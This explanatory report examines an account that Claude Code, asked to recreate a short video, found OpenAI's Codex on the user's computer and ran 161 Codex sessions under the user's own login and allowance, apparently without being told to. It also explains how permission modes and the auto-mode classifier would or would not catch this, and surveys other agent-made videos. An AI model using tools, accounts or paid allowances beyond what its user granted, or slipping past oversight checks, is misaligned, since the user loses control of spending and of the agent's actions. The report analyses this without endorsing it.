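# Claude Code's use of 161 Codex sessions to make a video

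## What Anant reported, and the two programs involved

In October 2026, a user named Anant reported that he had asked Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming tool, to recreate a 63-second animated video. Claude Code found Codex, a competing tool from OpenAI, installed on his computer and started 161 Codex sessions to generate about 700 frames.

Anant's original post and any replies to it were unavailable, so his exact wording, the site and date of posting, how the video looked, and any figures he gave for time or cost are unknown. The only source is his own account, which is believable because both programs could do what he described in October 2026 and his numbers are consistent with each other. But that is fairly weak evidence that it is true, and most of the details needed to judge whether Claude Code did anything its user should object to are missing.

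### Coding agents and sessions

Claude Code and Codex are both coding agents, programs in which a language model works towards a goal by reading files, running commands and acting on the results. When asked to fix a bug, a plain chatbot replies with advice, while a coding agent opens the file, changes it, runs the tests, reads the error message and repeats these steps until the tests pass or it gives up. Despite the name, a coding agent can also use commands to sort photographs, convert recordings or assemble a video from a folder of pictures. Commands can start other programs too, so Claude Code can run Codex if it is installed.

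According to *亲历者讲述：Claude Code是怎样炼成的？*, a history of the product by the Chinese technology outlet 钛媒体, Claude Code first appeared in February 2025 as a tool for the terminal, the text window in which programmers type commands, and could already read code, edit files and run commands by itself. Codex came a little later. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) writes in *2026 in LLMs (so far)* that both programs made frequent mistakes until November 2025, when a new model from each company made them "reliable enough to use on a day-to-day basis".

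Codex comes in several forms, and the command-line version is the most relevant here. *OpenAI Codex*, a lesson for programmers from the software company Sanity, describes it as running in the user's terminal, reading the project's files, making edits and working through tasks autonomously. Claude Code could be described in nearly the same terms. Codex requires a ChatGPT account on a plan that includes it, such as Plus, Pro or Business. 钛媒体's *Codex开始“反杀”Claude Code了吗？* reported that Codex had reached 20 million active users by 22 August 2026. That figure does not show how many of them also used Claude Code, but having both on one computer would hardly have been unusual for a programmer by October.

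A session is one run of an agent, with its own instructions and working memory. A person or another program gives it a task, and it works on the task and then stops. The next session starts without any information from earlier sessions unless its instructions or files provide it. Anthropic described a setup like this in a February 2026 engineering post. A loop kept starting new Claude Code sessions, each in a fresh container (a sealed-off workspace), and the agents avoided duplicating work by leaving small text files that marked tasks as taken.

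One installed copy of Codex can start any number of sessions, in a row or side by side, so the 161 sessions did not require 161 copies on Anant's computer and need not have run at the same time. Typing each command by hand would be tiring for a person, but a program that can write a loop can easily start that many sessions. In an account of building the Android version of its Sora video app with Codex, OpenAI listed "massively parallel, disposable execution" among the tool's strengths and said that most people will never push the limits of how many sessions they could run at once.

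### Why Claude Code would need another program

Claude, the language model inside Claude Code, writes text and code but does not output pictures directly, so it has two ways to make an animation. It can write a program that computes every picture from shapes, colours and movements (code-drawn animation), or it can get the pictures from an image model, which produces them from a written description and sometimes reference pictures.

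凤凰网's *一个PPT狂揽700万浏览，Claude新模型疑似提前曝光，代码做动漫惊艳全网* (2026), a Chinese news report on a wave of Claude-made animations that November, explains that Claude made the characters, the scenes and even the music by writing code, whereas models such as Seedance and Veo generate video directly. One of the animations ran 65 seconds, two seconds longer than the video Anant wanted, so length alone did not force Claude Code to look for outside help. The comparison is loose, though, because users suspected that a newer, unannounced Claude model had made the November animations.

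Recreating an existing video is also a different job from inventing one. An agent that invents a story can pick characters that are easy to draw in code. An agent with an original to match has to hit somebody else's style, and if that style is painterly, or full of faces and cloth, describing it in code gets laborious fast. An image model would be the natural tool. (What Anant's original looked like is unknown, so this is a guess about motive in the loosest sense: a reason why the step would have made sense.)

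Codex can supply the image model. In July 2026 Willison (2026) asked Codex for a custom "pet", a small animated figure that sits on the desktop and gives updates on Codex's work. He asked for a pelican riding a bicycle, and told Codex to keep notes and save every intermediate step. Codex, running OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol, did the rest in several rounds with gpt-image-2, an OpenAI image model. It began with a single reference picture of the character on a flat magenta background, a colour that a program can later cut away. It then sent gpt-image-2 that picture with a new prompt, and got back one image containing four frames of the pelican waving a wing, which became a short looping animation.

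What Anant described is close to what Willison did, but with Claude Code in Willison's place and an animation a minute long. On that reading, Claude Code needed pictures rather than a second programmer, and Codex was a way to get them that was already on the computer. This is an inference, because the known facts include Codex and frames but not gpt-image-2 or any other image model, and the Codex sessions could have written drawing code instead. But Claude Code writes drawing code well and can run several sessions of itself, so its use of Codex is much easier to explain if Codex supplied something Claude could not.

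### The arithmetic of 700 frames

The 700 frames Anant reported over 63 seconds come to about 11.1 a second, slightly below the 12 drawings a second common in hand-drawn animation. Cinema film conventionally runs at 24 frames a second, and hand-drawn animation commonly shows each drawing for two frames. The 65-second film in the report by 凤凰网 had 1,560 frames, which is exactly 24 a second.

| New pictures a second | Frames needed for 63 seconds | Average per session, over 161 sessions |
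|---|---|---|
| 11.1 (Anant's figure) | about 700 | 4.3 |
| 12 (common in hand-drawn animation) | 756 | 4.7 |
| 24 (a new picture in every frame) | 1,512 | 9.4 |

Claude Code most likely aimed for about 12 pictures a second. At that rate, the 56 missing pictures would fill less than five seconds, which a title card or a character standing still would cover. Rounding may also explain part of the gap, since "about 700" could mean 720. The count doesn't rule out other explanations, though. Claude Code could have had Codex generate the frames for some scenes and drawn the rest with code, or it could have produced extra frames by blending neighbouring ones. If the original video had a low frame rate, Claude Code might have matched it.

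The average of 4.3 frames a session is more informative because it changes little across the range of totals that "about" could cover. If the true count was anywhere from 650 to 750, the average would be between 4.0 and 4.7. Each session accounts for roughly four tenths of a second of screen time. These numbers fit small batches of neighbouring frames better than whole shots, which a human studio would more naturally give each animator. Whole shots would fit only if the video cut to a new shot two or three times every second.

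The average of 4.3 frames per session doesn't fit well with the idea that each session produced one sheet of four frames, like Willison's. Sheets of four from all 161 sessions would give 644 frames, not 700, and sheets of five would give 805. Output may also have varied between sessions. Some may have failed, repeated a bad batch, or made only reference pictures, while others may have made a dozen frames or more. If the 700 frames are only those used in the video, excluding rejects, then the sessions generated more than 4.3 pictures each on average.

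Batches this small can make the video inconsistent because sessions share no memory. One session may draw a character with a red scarf and the next with an orange one, and at four tenths of a second per session, the viewer would see the scarf flicker. Willison's Codex dealt with this by feeding the same reference picture back to the image model. For Anant's video to look consistent, something similar had to happen in all 161 sessions. Presumably Claude Code arranged this, divided up the scenes and put the frames in order. Whether it worked is unknown, as is the quality of the video.

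### What is missing from the account

Distributed Thinking Systems' *When Codex Needed the Whole ChatGPT Conversation, It Turned to LogGPT* (2026), dated 15 October, describes another user's experience from the same month. The user asked Codex to move a long ChatGPT conversation into a development project. Codex chose LogGPT, a browser extension the user had written, and used it to recover 1,651 messages and 97 artifacts. The user writes, "I hadn't told it to use LogGPT." In Anant's account, Claude Code found Codex, which only hints that he hadn't told it to use Codex. Without his post, there is no way to check that "found" was his word.

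Overreach is the use of tools, accounts, money or data beyond what the user's request and settings allow. To judge whether Claude Code overreached, one would need to know the following details.

- The exact prompt. "Recreate this video" leaves the choice of tools open. "Recreate this video with anything you can find on my machine" comes close to an invitation, and "write a program that draws this video" points the other way.
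- Whether Anant had mentioned Codex at all. He could have done so in the prompt, earlier in the conversation, or in a file of standing instructions that Claude Code reads when it starts.
- The permission mode, which is the setting that decides which actions an agent may take without asking the user. Under a strict setting, Anant would probably have seen and approved the command that started Codex. Under a loose one, he may have learned of it when the work was done.
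- Whether Claude Code asked first. An agent can put a question to its user in any mode, and a clear "yes" from Anant would end most of the argument.
- Which Claude model was running, since one model's conduct is poor evidence about another's. There are many candidates. Latent Space's *Claude Code’s Next Era* (2026), published on 29 September, lists Sonnet 5 and Fable 5 from June, Opus 5 from July and Fable 5.1 after that, and its subtitle adds Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5. Claude Fable 5.2 is not a candidate, because Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #194*, places its release in the week of 12 November. On the Codex side the model is equally unknown.
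- Whether the sessions ran at once or in turn. At five minutes each, to take a made-up figure, 161 sessions in a row would last over 13 hours, and Anant would have had all that time to notice and stop them. Run together, they could have been over before he looked at the screen.
- How many frames Claude Code threw away. If it kept nearly everything, 700 frames is roughly what the task cost in pictures. If it kept one in five, the sessions generated some 3,500.
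- Who paid, and how. Since Codex needs an account, the copy on Anant's computer must have had a working login for the sessions to run, most likely his own. A subscription such as those Sanity lists might have absorbed the work with no extra charge, though it could have used up an allowance he wanted for something else. Under metered use, where the provider bills by quantity, every session would have added to a bill.

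## How Claude Code can start Codex and collect its pictures

Claude Code can start Codex by running the command `codex exec`. According to *Non-interactive mode*, a page of OpenAI's developer documentation, the command takes a written instruction, runs one session without opening the usual interactive window, prints a final message and stops. OpenAI intends it for scripts, but Claude Code can send Codex the same command a script would.

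Other AI programs used to have a second documented way to start Codex, a server mode that let them call it as a tool. OpenAI removed the command for it on 5 September 2026, according to Morph, a company that sells tools for coding agents. `codex exec` is therefore the most likely way Claude Code started the 161 sessions that October.

Other people had already packaged this method as a skill, a folder of instructions and scripts that an agent loads when a task calls for it. skills.sh's *gpt-image-2* describes one whose script runs `codex exec` with image generation switched on, then extracts the picture from the file in which Codex records the session. skills.sh's *imagegen* describes another that makes pictures only through `codex exec`. The skills directory SkillsMP lists a version packaged for Claude Code. So Claude Code could get pictures this way. It is not known whether Anant had installed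 such a skill and forgotten about it. If he had, Claude Code's "finding" Codex would be much less surprising.

### The steps on an ordinary computer

Some of the steps below are features that OpenAI or others document. The rest are a reconstruction of what an agent would sensibly do.

1. Claude Code checks which programs the computer has. The command `which codex` prints Codex's location if it is there. An agent with a video to make would probably look for FFmpeg too, a free command-line program for cutting and joining video. This step is reconstruction, though Anant's report that Claude Code found Codex implies something like it.

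2. It reads Codex's help text, usually with `codex exec --help`, to learn the options. This is also reconstruction, and the model may know the command well enough to skip it.

3. It takes the original video apart. FFmpeg can save stills at any chosen rate for Claude to look at. This is reconstruction again, but some such step is hard to avoid when the job is to match an existing video.

4. It starts Codex with a written instruction. OpenAI documents this step in detail. A session can only read files by default, so Claude Code would add `--sandbox workspace-write` to let it save files in the project folder. Codex also insists on running inside a Git repository (a folder whose changes the version-control program Git tracks). A new folder full of video stills usually isn't one, so the first attempt might well fail, and Claude Code would then either set up Git or add the option that skips the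 check.

5. Codex uses the login already stored on the machine. This too is documented: `codex exec` reuses the saved login by default, so nobody has to type a password.

6. Codex generates the pictures and Claude Code collects them. *Image Generation in Codex CLI* (2026), a guide from April, explains that Codex has a built-in image tool, which a user can call by adding `$imagegen` to the instruction or just by asking for a picture. The files land in a folder of Codex's own, normally `~/.codex/generated_images/`, and Codex can move them to the project afterwards. Claude Code knows that a session is over when the command finishes.

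7. Claude Code looks at the pictures and repeats the failures. The looking is reconstruction. Documented features make the repeating easy, since Codex can report a failed turn in a form that programs can read, and `codex exec resume` continues an old session with its memory intact. A retry therefore needn't add to the count of sessions.

8. It joins the frames. If the files have numbered names, one FFmpeg command turns them into a video and can copy the sound from the original. This is reconstruction.

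Written out, step 4 could be as short as this:

```
cat prompts/037.txt | codex exec - --sandbox workspace-write -o logs/037.txt
```

The first part feeds a prepared instruction to Codex, and `-o` saves Codex's final message to a file. A loop can repeat that line with a new number each time.

Step 7 matters more than it may seem to. In *Bug Report*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a user describes most image requests through Codex failing because of a shared limit of 4,000 input images a minute. The failed requests came back with the status code that normally means success. A script that checked only the code would have carried on with frames missing, so a careful one checks that each picture exists. (The limit counted pictures sent to the model, and an animation that leans on reference drawings sends a lot of them.)

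### Which image model drew the pictures

The best-documented case of Codex producing animation frames is the pelican made in July for a desktop pet. Willison (2026) published every generated image, the combined sheets of frames and the finished loops in *simonw/pedalican*. The prompt for the reference drawing first described a round, cream-white baby pelican with an orange bill, on a tiny sky-blue bicycle. It then specified a single centred pose, fully visible, easy to animate and readable at 192 by 208 pixels. The skills containing Codex's instructions are open source, so another agent could copy the method.

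A pet is much easier to make than a minute of film. The pelican has no scenery behind it, the camera never moves, and each loop only has to match the reference drawing. In a film, neighbouring frames also have to match each other, including their backgrounds. Willison's case shows that Codex can run the process from a prompt to a short animation, but it is weak evidence about how a 63-second video would turn out.

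Willison's Codex used gpt-image-2, which OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-image-2* had announced for Codex in the spring. By October, Codex probably used a newer model, since OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026), dated 8 September, said that Images 2.5 was rolling out that day to Codex users on every plan. But gen-ai.news' *ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026) reported that users were getting different models at different times, and an enterprise price list that OpenAI was still publishing in late October names GPT-Image-2.0 as the image model in Codex. Price lists often lag behind products, so the announcement deserves more weight, but an individual user could have had either model.

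The difference would have mattered for a job like this. OpenAI claims that the new model cuts waiting time by up to half and is better at preserving the subjects of reference pictures, though these claims are about photos and edits rather than animation.

### An invented example

Claude Code could split 700 frames into batches of five and use one session per batch, which would take 140 of the 161 sessions. Of the remaining 21, six could make reference drawings (three characters, two places and a sheet that sets the drawing style), and 15 could redo failed batches, enough for about one batch in nine. Every number here except the 700 and the 161 is made up, and other splits would fit those two numbers equally well.

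Because sessions share no memory, each instruction has to be complete in itself. The one for batch 37 might read:

> Use the image tool to draw frames 181 to 185 of a cartoon. First look at refs/fox.png, refs/kitchen.png and refs/style.png. The fox has a red scarf and no other clothes. Copy the poses and the camera position from original/0181.png to original/0185.png. Make every frame the same size as the originals, with no text and no border. Save them as frames/0181.png to frames/0185.png and change no other file. If the image tool fails or refuses, stop and report the reason. Do not draw a replacement with code.

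The last sentence guards against a failure specific to coding agents. If its image request fails, a Codex session can easily write a short program that draws a rough fox shape instead. The file would have the right name, so Claude Code would notice the substitution only if it looked at the picture.

This instruction also leaves out the finished frame 180, which would help batch 37 follow smoothly from batch 36. Including it would make each batch wait for the one before. At five minutes a session, running ten at a time would take about an hour and a half, while running them one after another would take more than half a day. An agent that had to finish quickly would work from the originals and accept some jumps between batches.

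### What Claude Code would have asked first

Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes six permission modes for Claude Code. In Manual mode, Claude Code reads files freely but asks before most other actions. In `acceptEdits` mode, it can also change files in the project folder without asking, and in plan mode it investigates without editing anything. In `dontAsk` mode, it refuses whatever the user hasn't approved in advance. In `bypassPermissions` mode, it runs almost everything, a mode Anthropic recommends only on isolated machines.

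The sixth, auto mode, matters most here because it was the starting mode for Pro, Max and Team subscribers. In this mode, Claude Code doesn't ask the user about routine actions. A second model, the classifier, reviews them and blocks those that go beyond the request or look dangerous. Auto mode became the default in version 2.1.228, and Anthropic's *Claude Code changelog* lists version 2.1.277 on 18 September 2026, so subscribers who kept the program updated would have had the new default by October. People using an API key (a code that lets software use a model under metered billing) or an Enterprise plan still started in Manual mode, as did anyone who had chosen it.

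The table shows how the two modes apply to the steps above. Its entries are inferences from Anthropic's general rules, since the documentation doesn't discuss this pipeline.

| Step | Does Manual mode ask? | Does auto mode ask? | Does one approval cover later ones? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look for Codex | Probably not, since this only reads | No | No approval needed |
| Read the help text | Probably | No; the classifier reviews it | Yes, for the same command |
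| Cut the original into stills | Yes | No; the classifier reviews it | Yes, if the saved approval covers FFmpeg generally |
| Start a Codex session | Yes | No; the classifier reviews it | Yes, with a broad approval or a single script |
| Use the stored login | No separate question | No separate question | Comes with starting Codex |
| Look at the pictures | No, inside the project folder | Possibly once, if they are still in Codex's folder | Yes, if the user allows such reads |
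| Repeat a failed batch | As for starting Codex | As for starting Codex | As for starting Codex |
| Join the frames | Yes | No; the classifier reviews it | Yes, if the saved approval covers FFmpeg generally |

In Manual mode, how often Claude Code asks for approval depends on how it writes its commands. According to Claude Code Playbook's *Permission Modes*, a third-party guide, approval of a shell command can persist for the whole project folder, while approval of file edits lasts until the session ends. But every Codex session has a different instruction, so approving one exact command would cover only that session. A rule allowing any command that starts with `codex exec` would cover all 161. Claude Code could also put the loop in a script and ask to run it. The user would then approve every session at once, and might not know how many there were without reading the script.

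In auto mode, whether Claude Code can start Codex depends on the classifier. Since version 2.1.198, Anthropic's list of blocked actions has included running a third-party agent "with isolation and per-action approval disabled". An ordinary `codex exec` command would probably pass because Codex stays isolated in its own sandbox, but a command that turned the sandbox off should be blocked. The classifier also blocks flags that disable a safety guard, which might include the option to skip Codex's Git check. If the classifier blocked that option, Claude Code would probably set up a Git repository and try again. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in total, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

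Anthropic's published list has no entry for using the user's allowance with another company. Auto mode also nudges Claude to keep working rather than stop to ask clarifying questions. This suggests that a subscriber with default settings would most likely have learned about Codex from the text scrolling past or from the finished video.

A user could have prevented Claude Code from starting Codex by objecting in advance. The classifier treats a limit stated in conversation, such as "don't use other AI tools", as a reason to block matching actions. That protection can be lost in a long job, because Claude Code condenses old parts of the conversation and may drop the message that set the limit. A deny rule against the `codex` command is more reliable, because Claude Code applies deny rules in every mode, even `bypassPermissions`.

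### What limits Codex once it is running

When Claude Code starts its own helper sessions, the classifier checks the task, each action and the finished work. Codex isn't one of these helpers, so the classifier receives the command that starts Codex but doesn't review what Codex does next. Anthropic also removes the results of commands from the classifier's input. Once Codex is running, OpenAI's controls apply to its actions.

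OpenAI's *Codex — full documentation* (March 2026 version) divides Codex's permissions into a sandbox and an approval policy. The sandbox has three settings: `read-only`, `workspace-write` (Codex can change files in the project folder and temporary folders) and `danger-full-access`. The operating system enforces the sandbox, through Seatbelt on a Mac and Landlock on Linux, so the model can't override it. Commands that Codex runs have no network access by default. Image generation seems to work anyway, presumably because Codex itself contacts OpenAI for the picture and the network rule applies only to the commands its model writes.

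The approval policy sets when Codex stops to ask the user for approval. Under `on-request`, it asks before leaving the sandbox. Under `never`, it works within its existing limits without asking. A stricter policy, `untrusted`, under which Codex asked before doing anything except known-safe reads, was gone by the autumn. OpenAI's *Using Codex with your ChatGPT plan* tells people who still have `untrusted` in their settings to delete it, because Codex may otherwise fail to start. The same page describes auto-review, in which a separate reviewer checks some of the actions that would normally wait for the user's approval.

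None of this gives the user much say when another agent runs Codex. `codex exec` is meant to run without a conversation, with its sandbox and approval settings fixed beforehand. Claude Code writes the command, so it picks those settings unless the user or an administrator has already restricted them. For a batch of cartoon frames, the sensible choice is `workspace-write`, which confines the damage from a bad session mostly to the project folder. A bad session could still damage the finished frames, because they are in that folder.

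### Whose account pays

Claude Code's own work, including writing instructions and inspecting frames, counts against the user's Claude plan. The Codex sessions count against whichever OpenAI account the stored login belongs to. `codex exec` does not transfer the cost to Anthropic or check what started it.

With a ChatGPT login, the work counts against the subscription's Codex allowance. On some plans, Codex shares that allowance with ChatGPT Work (OpenAI's product for longer office tasks) and ChatGPT for Excel, so making frames could use up the allowance someone needs for a spreadsheet. Codex isn't subject to the separate caps on pictures in ordinary ChatGPT, which makes it attractive for making 700 pictures.

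How many sessions a user can run depends heavily on the plan and the model. Morph, citing OpenAI's price page as of 7 October, reports that a $20 Plus subscription allowed 15 to 160 messages every five hours with GPT-6.1 Sol, and 350 to 3,000 with the much cheaper GPT-6 Luna. Pro plans, from $100 a month, had only weekly limits. *Image Generation in Codex CLI* adds that turns with image generation use up the allowance three to five times faster than text turns. If that April figure still held, and each session was one message, a Plus subscriber could run between 3 and 53 picture sessions every five hours on Sol. All 161 would then take between about 15 hours and 11 days. On Luna, they might all fit in one five-hour window. Weekly limits could stop the work sooner in any of these cases.

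A subscription at least limits the damage. When the allowance runs out, OpenAI lets Codex finish the turn in progress, subject to fair use. The user then has to wait, upgrade, use a saved reset or buy credits. The limit is weaker for a user who has already bought credits.

Metered use lacks that protection, but it costs little at low quality. The April guide puts a low-quality square picture from gpt-image-2 at about $0.011, so 700 would cost about $7.70. Morph estimates that a small bug fix with GPT-6 Sol costs 15 cents, so 161 sessions of that size would add about $24. The total is roughly $32, and rejected frames, reference pictures or a higher quality setting would raise it. These are estimates for a hypothetical job and don't show what Anant paid.

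According to the April guide, setting an OpenAI API key in the environment switches image generation from the subscription to API prices, so a user can end up on metered billing by accident. Projects often keep such keys in a file named `.env`, and Anthropic allows Claude Code in auto mode to read that file and send each key to the service it belongs to. An agent that hit the subscription limit halfway through could therefore continue at API prices without asking anybody.

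### What the companies allow

OpenAI openly supports other software running Codex. OpenAI's *非交互模式*, the Chinese edition of its `codex exec` page, still had the same defaults in September 2026. It recommends API keys for automation because they are easier to issue and replace, but it also allows a ChatGPT login on trusted machines for people who need to run Codex under their own account. The ChatGPT Terms of Use apply to anyone who signs in this way, except business customers, who are covered by their business agreement. The documentation doesn't specifically mention a competitor's agent starting Codex, but it makes it hard to argue that a script on the account holder's own computer misuses Codex merely by starting it.

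Anthropic's best-known restriction applies when outside tools run Claude, rather than when Claude Code runs them. In May 2026 Anthropic let subscribers use their Claude plans with outside agent tools such as OpenClaw again, but charged that use to a separate monthly credit, as Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* reported. It did this because of cost, since a person might send a few hundred prompts a day, while an agent can generate thousands of requests. If Codex had been running Claude through one of those tools, that credit might have applied. When Claude Code runs Codex, the user is in Anthropic's own product and OpenAI handles the extra load. Anthropic's rule against unsandboxed third-party agents also implies that it expects Claude Code to start other companies' agents sometimes, and objects mainly to starting them without safeguards.

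## Other videos made by coding agents in 2026

Claude Code could have tried to make Anant's video without Codex. By October 2026, people were posting minute-long animations that Claude had drawn entirely in code, and others had connected Claude to image, music and voice models. Using another company's model was common in such projects, but Anant's video was unusual because almost every frame was generated as a separate picture. None of the longer videos below was made that way.

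### Animation drawn in code

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and users began posting videos drawn with code almost at once. *Opus 5.5代码直出视频刷屏！审美暴打GPT* (2026), a round-up published two days after the release by the Chinese AI news outlet 量子位, describes a grainy 78-second animation that took 45 minutes to make. Another user got a 30-second film of about ten shots in the style of paper stop-motion. A third had Claude tell the story of its own creation in ink-style drawings.

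The 78-second animation is the most useful comparison with Anant's case because it was longer than his video and came from a model that anyone could use by October. Claude Code could therefore draw a minute of animation by itself in under an hour if it was running that model, although matching a minute of someone else's video is harder.

This ability had been growing since the summer. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 5 pushes prompt-to-game AI* describes games in which the earlier Opus 5 wrote the shapes, surface textures and sometimes the music as code. One was a shooter by Matt Shumer, who said the game used no outside material.

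In October a tester who posts as Chetaslua published a 30-second film of a human life. Claude drew every frame in JavaScript. 新智元's *神秘Claude Next偷跑上线，4行提示手搓3D电影级大片* (2026) describes an embryo, a small girl measuring her height against a door frame, and an old person alone in an armchair seen earlier in the film. Chetaslua wrote that he had been wrong to expect image and video models to last another month before becoming obsolete.

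量子位's *Claude疑似新模型曝光！代码直出画面音效，《汉密尔顿》都做出来了* (2026) reports that the film took two prompts totalling four lines, two hours of work and 27 million tokens (the fragments of text by which providers measure use). At Opus 5.5's prices of $4 per million tokens read and $20 per million written, those tokens would cost between $108 and $540, before any discount for text the model reads repeatedly. Low-quality pictures for all 700 of Anant's frames would have cost much less at API prices, though Claude's own work would have added to that.

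Chetaslua's next film, posted on 2 November, was closer to Anant's in length. 凤凰网科技's *连续2小时40分钟纯代码生成66秒动画，Anthropic新旗舰Fable 5.5实测曝光* (2026) reports that, by his account, it runs for 66 seconds at 24 frames a second, and Claude spent 2 hours and 40 minutes writing and running code without help. That makes 1,584 frames, more than twice Anant's total. The film has a fox, paper birds and drifting clouds. According to Chetaslua, Claude used no image or video tools and no outside pictures, sound samples or fonts, and wrote Python code to produce the music and sound effects.

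He credited the film to Claude Fable 5.5, which Anthropic had neither released nor confirmed. (The next Fable release, later that month, was 5.2.) Testers that autumn believed that Anthropic was sending some Opus 5.5 requests to a newer model. To check, they turned off web search and asked Claude about VoxelBench, a test of building 3D scenes from small blocks, because they thought only a newer model would know of it. 新智元 warned that testers can't identify a model from one such question. A user called Lumina compared output from the supposed new model with ordinary Opus 5.5 output and found it only slightly better, if at all. The films are therefore decent evidence that some Claude model could draw a minute of animation, but they are a poor way to tell which model it was.

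The trend continued in late November, when a user called fluxxrider asked Claude for the most elaborate and stunning slide deck it could make about the future of AI, without specifying a style or supplying any material. 爱范儿's *Claude Opus 5.6 做出了史上最牛的 PPT，直接杀死比赛？* (2026) reports that Claude took 42 minutes and used the equivalent of $90 at API prices. According to 凤凰网, the result was a web page of about 5 megabytes with 13 scenes, and it moved more like a film than a presentation.

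### donald's challenge

In late September, a user called donald came across *Claude Pop*, a music video by NotinReality. He gave Opus 5.5 the link and the audio, and told it to keep the song and replace all the pictures. According to 量子位's *马斯克激情转发！Opus 5.5代码直出音乐MV火了* (2026), he talked to his computer for five minutes and then left it alone. Over 12 hours, Claude planned the shots, wrote the code and added the transitions, producing a new video 2 minutes and 21 seconds long.

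He then published his prompt of about 9,500 characters, and other people started remaking the same video. Five minutes of speech is usually four or five thousand characters, so the prompt probably contained more than a transcript. Pleometric turned the song into the theme of an anime about a technological apocalypse, with a red-haired heroine and a pixelated stage. mexicat chose brighter pictures and had Claude adjust the finished video instead of trying to get everything right in one go. anabology added an image model and made a video more than five minutes long, which Elon Musk reposted.

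Thariq, a member of the Claude Code team, complained that a post about one of these videos presented Claude as having done everything in one go, when the prompt ran to 10,000 characters and came with skills, examples and API keys. A user called Movez analyzed the process and attributed 10% of it to the prompt and 90% to a production framework, though these figures are not measurements. Movez recommends making a style guide from reference pictures, listing when the beats fall, and checking rough previews before rendering in full, then having Claude pick out the three worst problems, fix them and render again.

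One of Movez's own films, a watercolour-style short, took 163 model calls and nearly seven hours. The number is close to Anant's 161 Codex sessions only by coincidence, since a call is normally one request to a model and a single session can make many.

Anant's task resembles the challenge because he also started from an existing video, but he wanted to recreate it, while donald wanted new pictures for an old song. Anant's video was less than half as long as donald's. 量子位's account of the challenge does not mention Anant.

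### Claude as director of other models

anabology's version is the clearest case of Claude directing an image model through a long film. DoNews' *Opus5.5真能拍电影，Seedance危险了* explains that Claude itself generated none of the basic pictures. It wrote prompts for Midjourney, a commercial image model, which returned a key picture for each shot. Claude then wrote code to move the camera, shift the figures and fade between scenes. Claude can't watch video, but it can look at stills, so it checked rendered frames for faces that had changed or captions that covered somebody, and corrected the code.

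According to DoNews, anabology spent five minutes on the prompt and a mood board (reference pictures and keywords that set a film's look), then went to bed for 12 hours. 量子位 describes the film as built on donald's method. If that is right, the five minutes exclude most of the preparation, which donald had already done.

Another user had Claude make a musical about itself. Suno generated the song, ElevenLabs supplied the voices, and Three.js, a library for 3D graphics in a browser, rendered the pictures. 量子位 thought Claude had probably called Suno and ElevenLabs itself. The user did not give the number of prompts, the time or the cost.

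*Made by mechanical means* (Rieseberg, 2026) describes a method between drawing in code and calling an image model. Rieseberg, who works on Claude, had Claude use the 3D program Blender to make a parody of a Werner Herzog documentary, and had it synthesise soundtracks from scratch. This was part of a website redesign that took roughly 60 threads, many in parallel. He directed much of it from his phone.

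In Dawn Drain's film from July 2026, outside models made both the still pictures and the moving clips. Drain began with a story and had Claude Code turn it into a script, scene by scene. Google's image model Nano Banana made reference pictures of the characters and places. Frames for each scene were then generated from those references and arranged in a storyboard. Claude also wrote separate prompts, with dialogue, for the video model Seedance 2.0, which made the moving clips. The film took about fifteen iterations, and the story alone had gone through five.

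The DoNews article also includes a test closer to Anant's request. Its writer asked Opus 5.5 to recreate a duel from the animated series *Yu-Gi-Oh! 5D's* and add a dragon that had never appeared in it. Claude used Midjourney for the key pictures and produced a minute and a half of video. One duellist looked right, but the other looked quite wrong. The dragon was recognizable as a dragon, but nearly everything else about it was wrong. Claude Code should have had a better chance with Anant's video, because Anant presumably had the whole original, while the DoNews writer gave Claude no frames to copy.

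In most of these cases, the users had clearly allowed outside tools. anabology gave Claude access to Midjourney. For an earlier film, the DoNews writer told Claude in the prompt that it could use any model except video generators, which would clearly have allowed it to start Codex. Nobody knows whether Anant's prompt contained anything similar.

| Video | Length | How the pictures were made | Working time | Time per second of video |
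|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grainy animation, September | 78 seconds | Code | 45 minutes | 35 seconds |
| Chetaslua's film of a life | About 30 seconds | Code | 2 hours | About 4 minutes |
| Chetaslua's fox film | 66 seconds | Code | 2 hours 40 minutes | 2 minutes 25 seconds |
| donald's music video | 2 minutes 21 seconds | Code, perhaps with outside tools | 12 hours | About 5 minutes |
| anabology's film | Over 5 minutes | Midjourney pictures moved by code | 12 hours | Under 2 minutes 25 seconds |
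| Anant's video | 63 seconds | Codex sessions, about 700 frames | Unknown | Unknown |

The times don't show that either method is faster. They probably depend more on how much checking and redoing each user asked for.

### Generated frames and drawn frames

An image model makes each picture afresh from a description and perhaps a reference drawing, and fills in everything they leave open. If it draws a boat at a jetty twice, the second boat may have an extra plank, the jetty may sit slightly lower, and the sky may be pinker. These differences hardly matter in two illustrations on different pages, but at 11 pictures a second they make the jetty appear to shake.

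Code avoids this because the program draws the same objects every time. Movez recommends writing the animation as a function of time, `seek(t)`, which computes the picture at t seconds. If the boat is 200 + 30t pixels from the left edge, it is at 320 after four seconds and at 335 half a second later, with exactly the same hull. The jetty's position doesn't depend on t, so it stays still. The computer can also render different parts of the film at the same time, and a bad shot can be replaced without changing the others.

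Changes also take less work when the film is written in code. If the user wants a green boat, Claude edits one line and renders the film again. With generated frames, every picture containing the boat has to be edited or replaced. If the boat appeared in half of Anant's 700 frames, 350 pictures would have to be redone, and each could introduce a new error. a16z's *The Next Frontier of Visual AI Is Code* calls each attempt with an image model "mostly a new roll of the dice". a16z is a venture-capital firm with an interest in what it recommends, but people who make generated films describe the same problem.

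*Claude Skills to Help You Prompt Seedance 2.0 and Nano Banana Pro* describes one such film, which took 133 generations and more than 7,500 credits. Its maker reports that half the results were trash. At that rate, 700 usable frames would take about 1,400 attempts, or almost nine for each of Anant's sessions. The comparison is rough because films built from generated clips fail in different ways from films built from single frames.

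*9 Hours, 65 Images* describes a less obvious cause of drift. Its writer wanted Claude Code to illustrate LinkedIn posts with consistent pictures of him and his cat, and spent nine hours and $13 on 65 images. He concluded that the drift came from a language model between him and the image model. It passed on only a written description of his reference photos, so the image model never received the photos themselves. Anant's job could have had two such intermediaries, Claude Code and Codex, and a reference picture could have been lost at either one. But an intermediary can pass on the picture itself, as Willison's Codex did when it gave the image model the reference drawing for the pelican.

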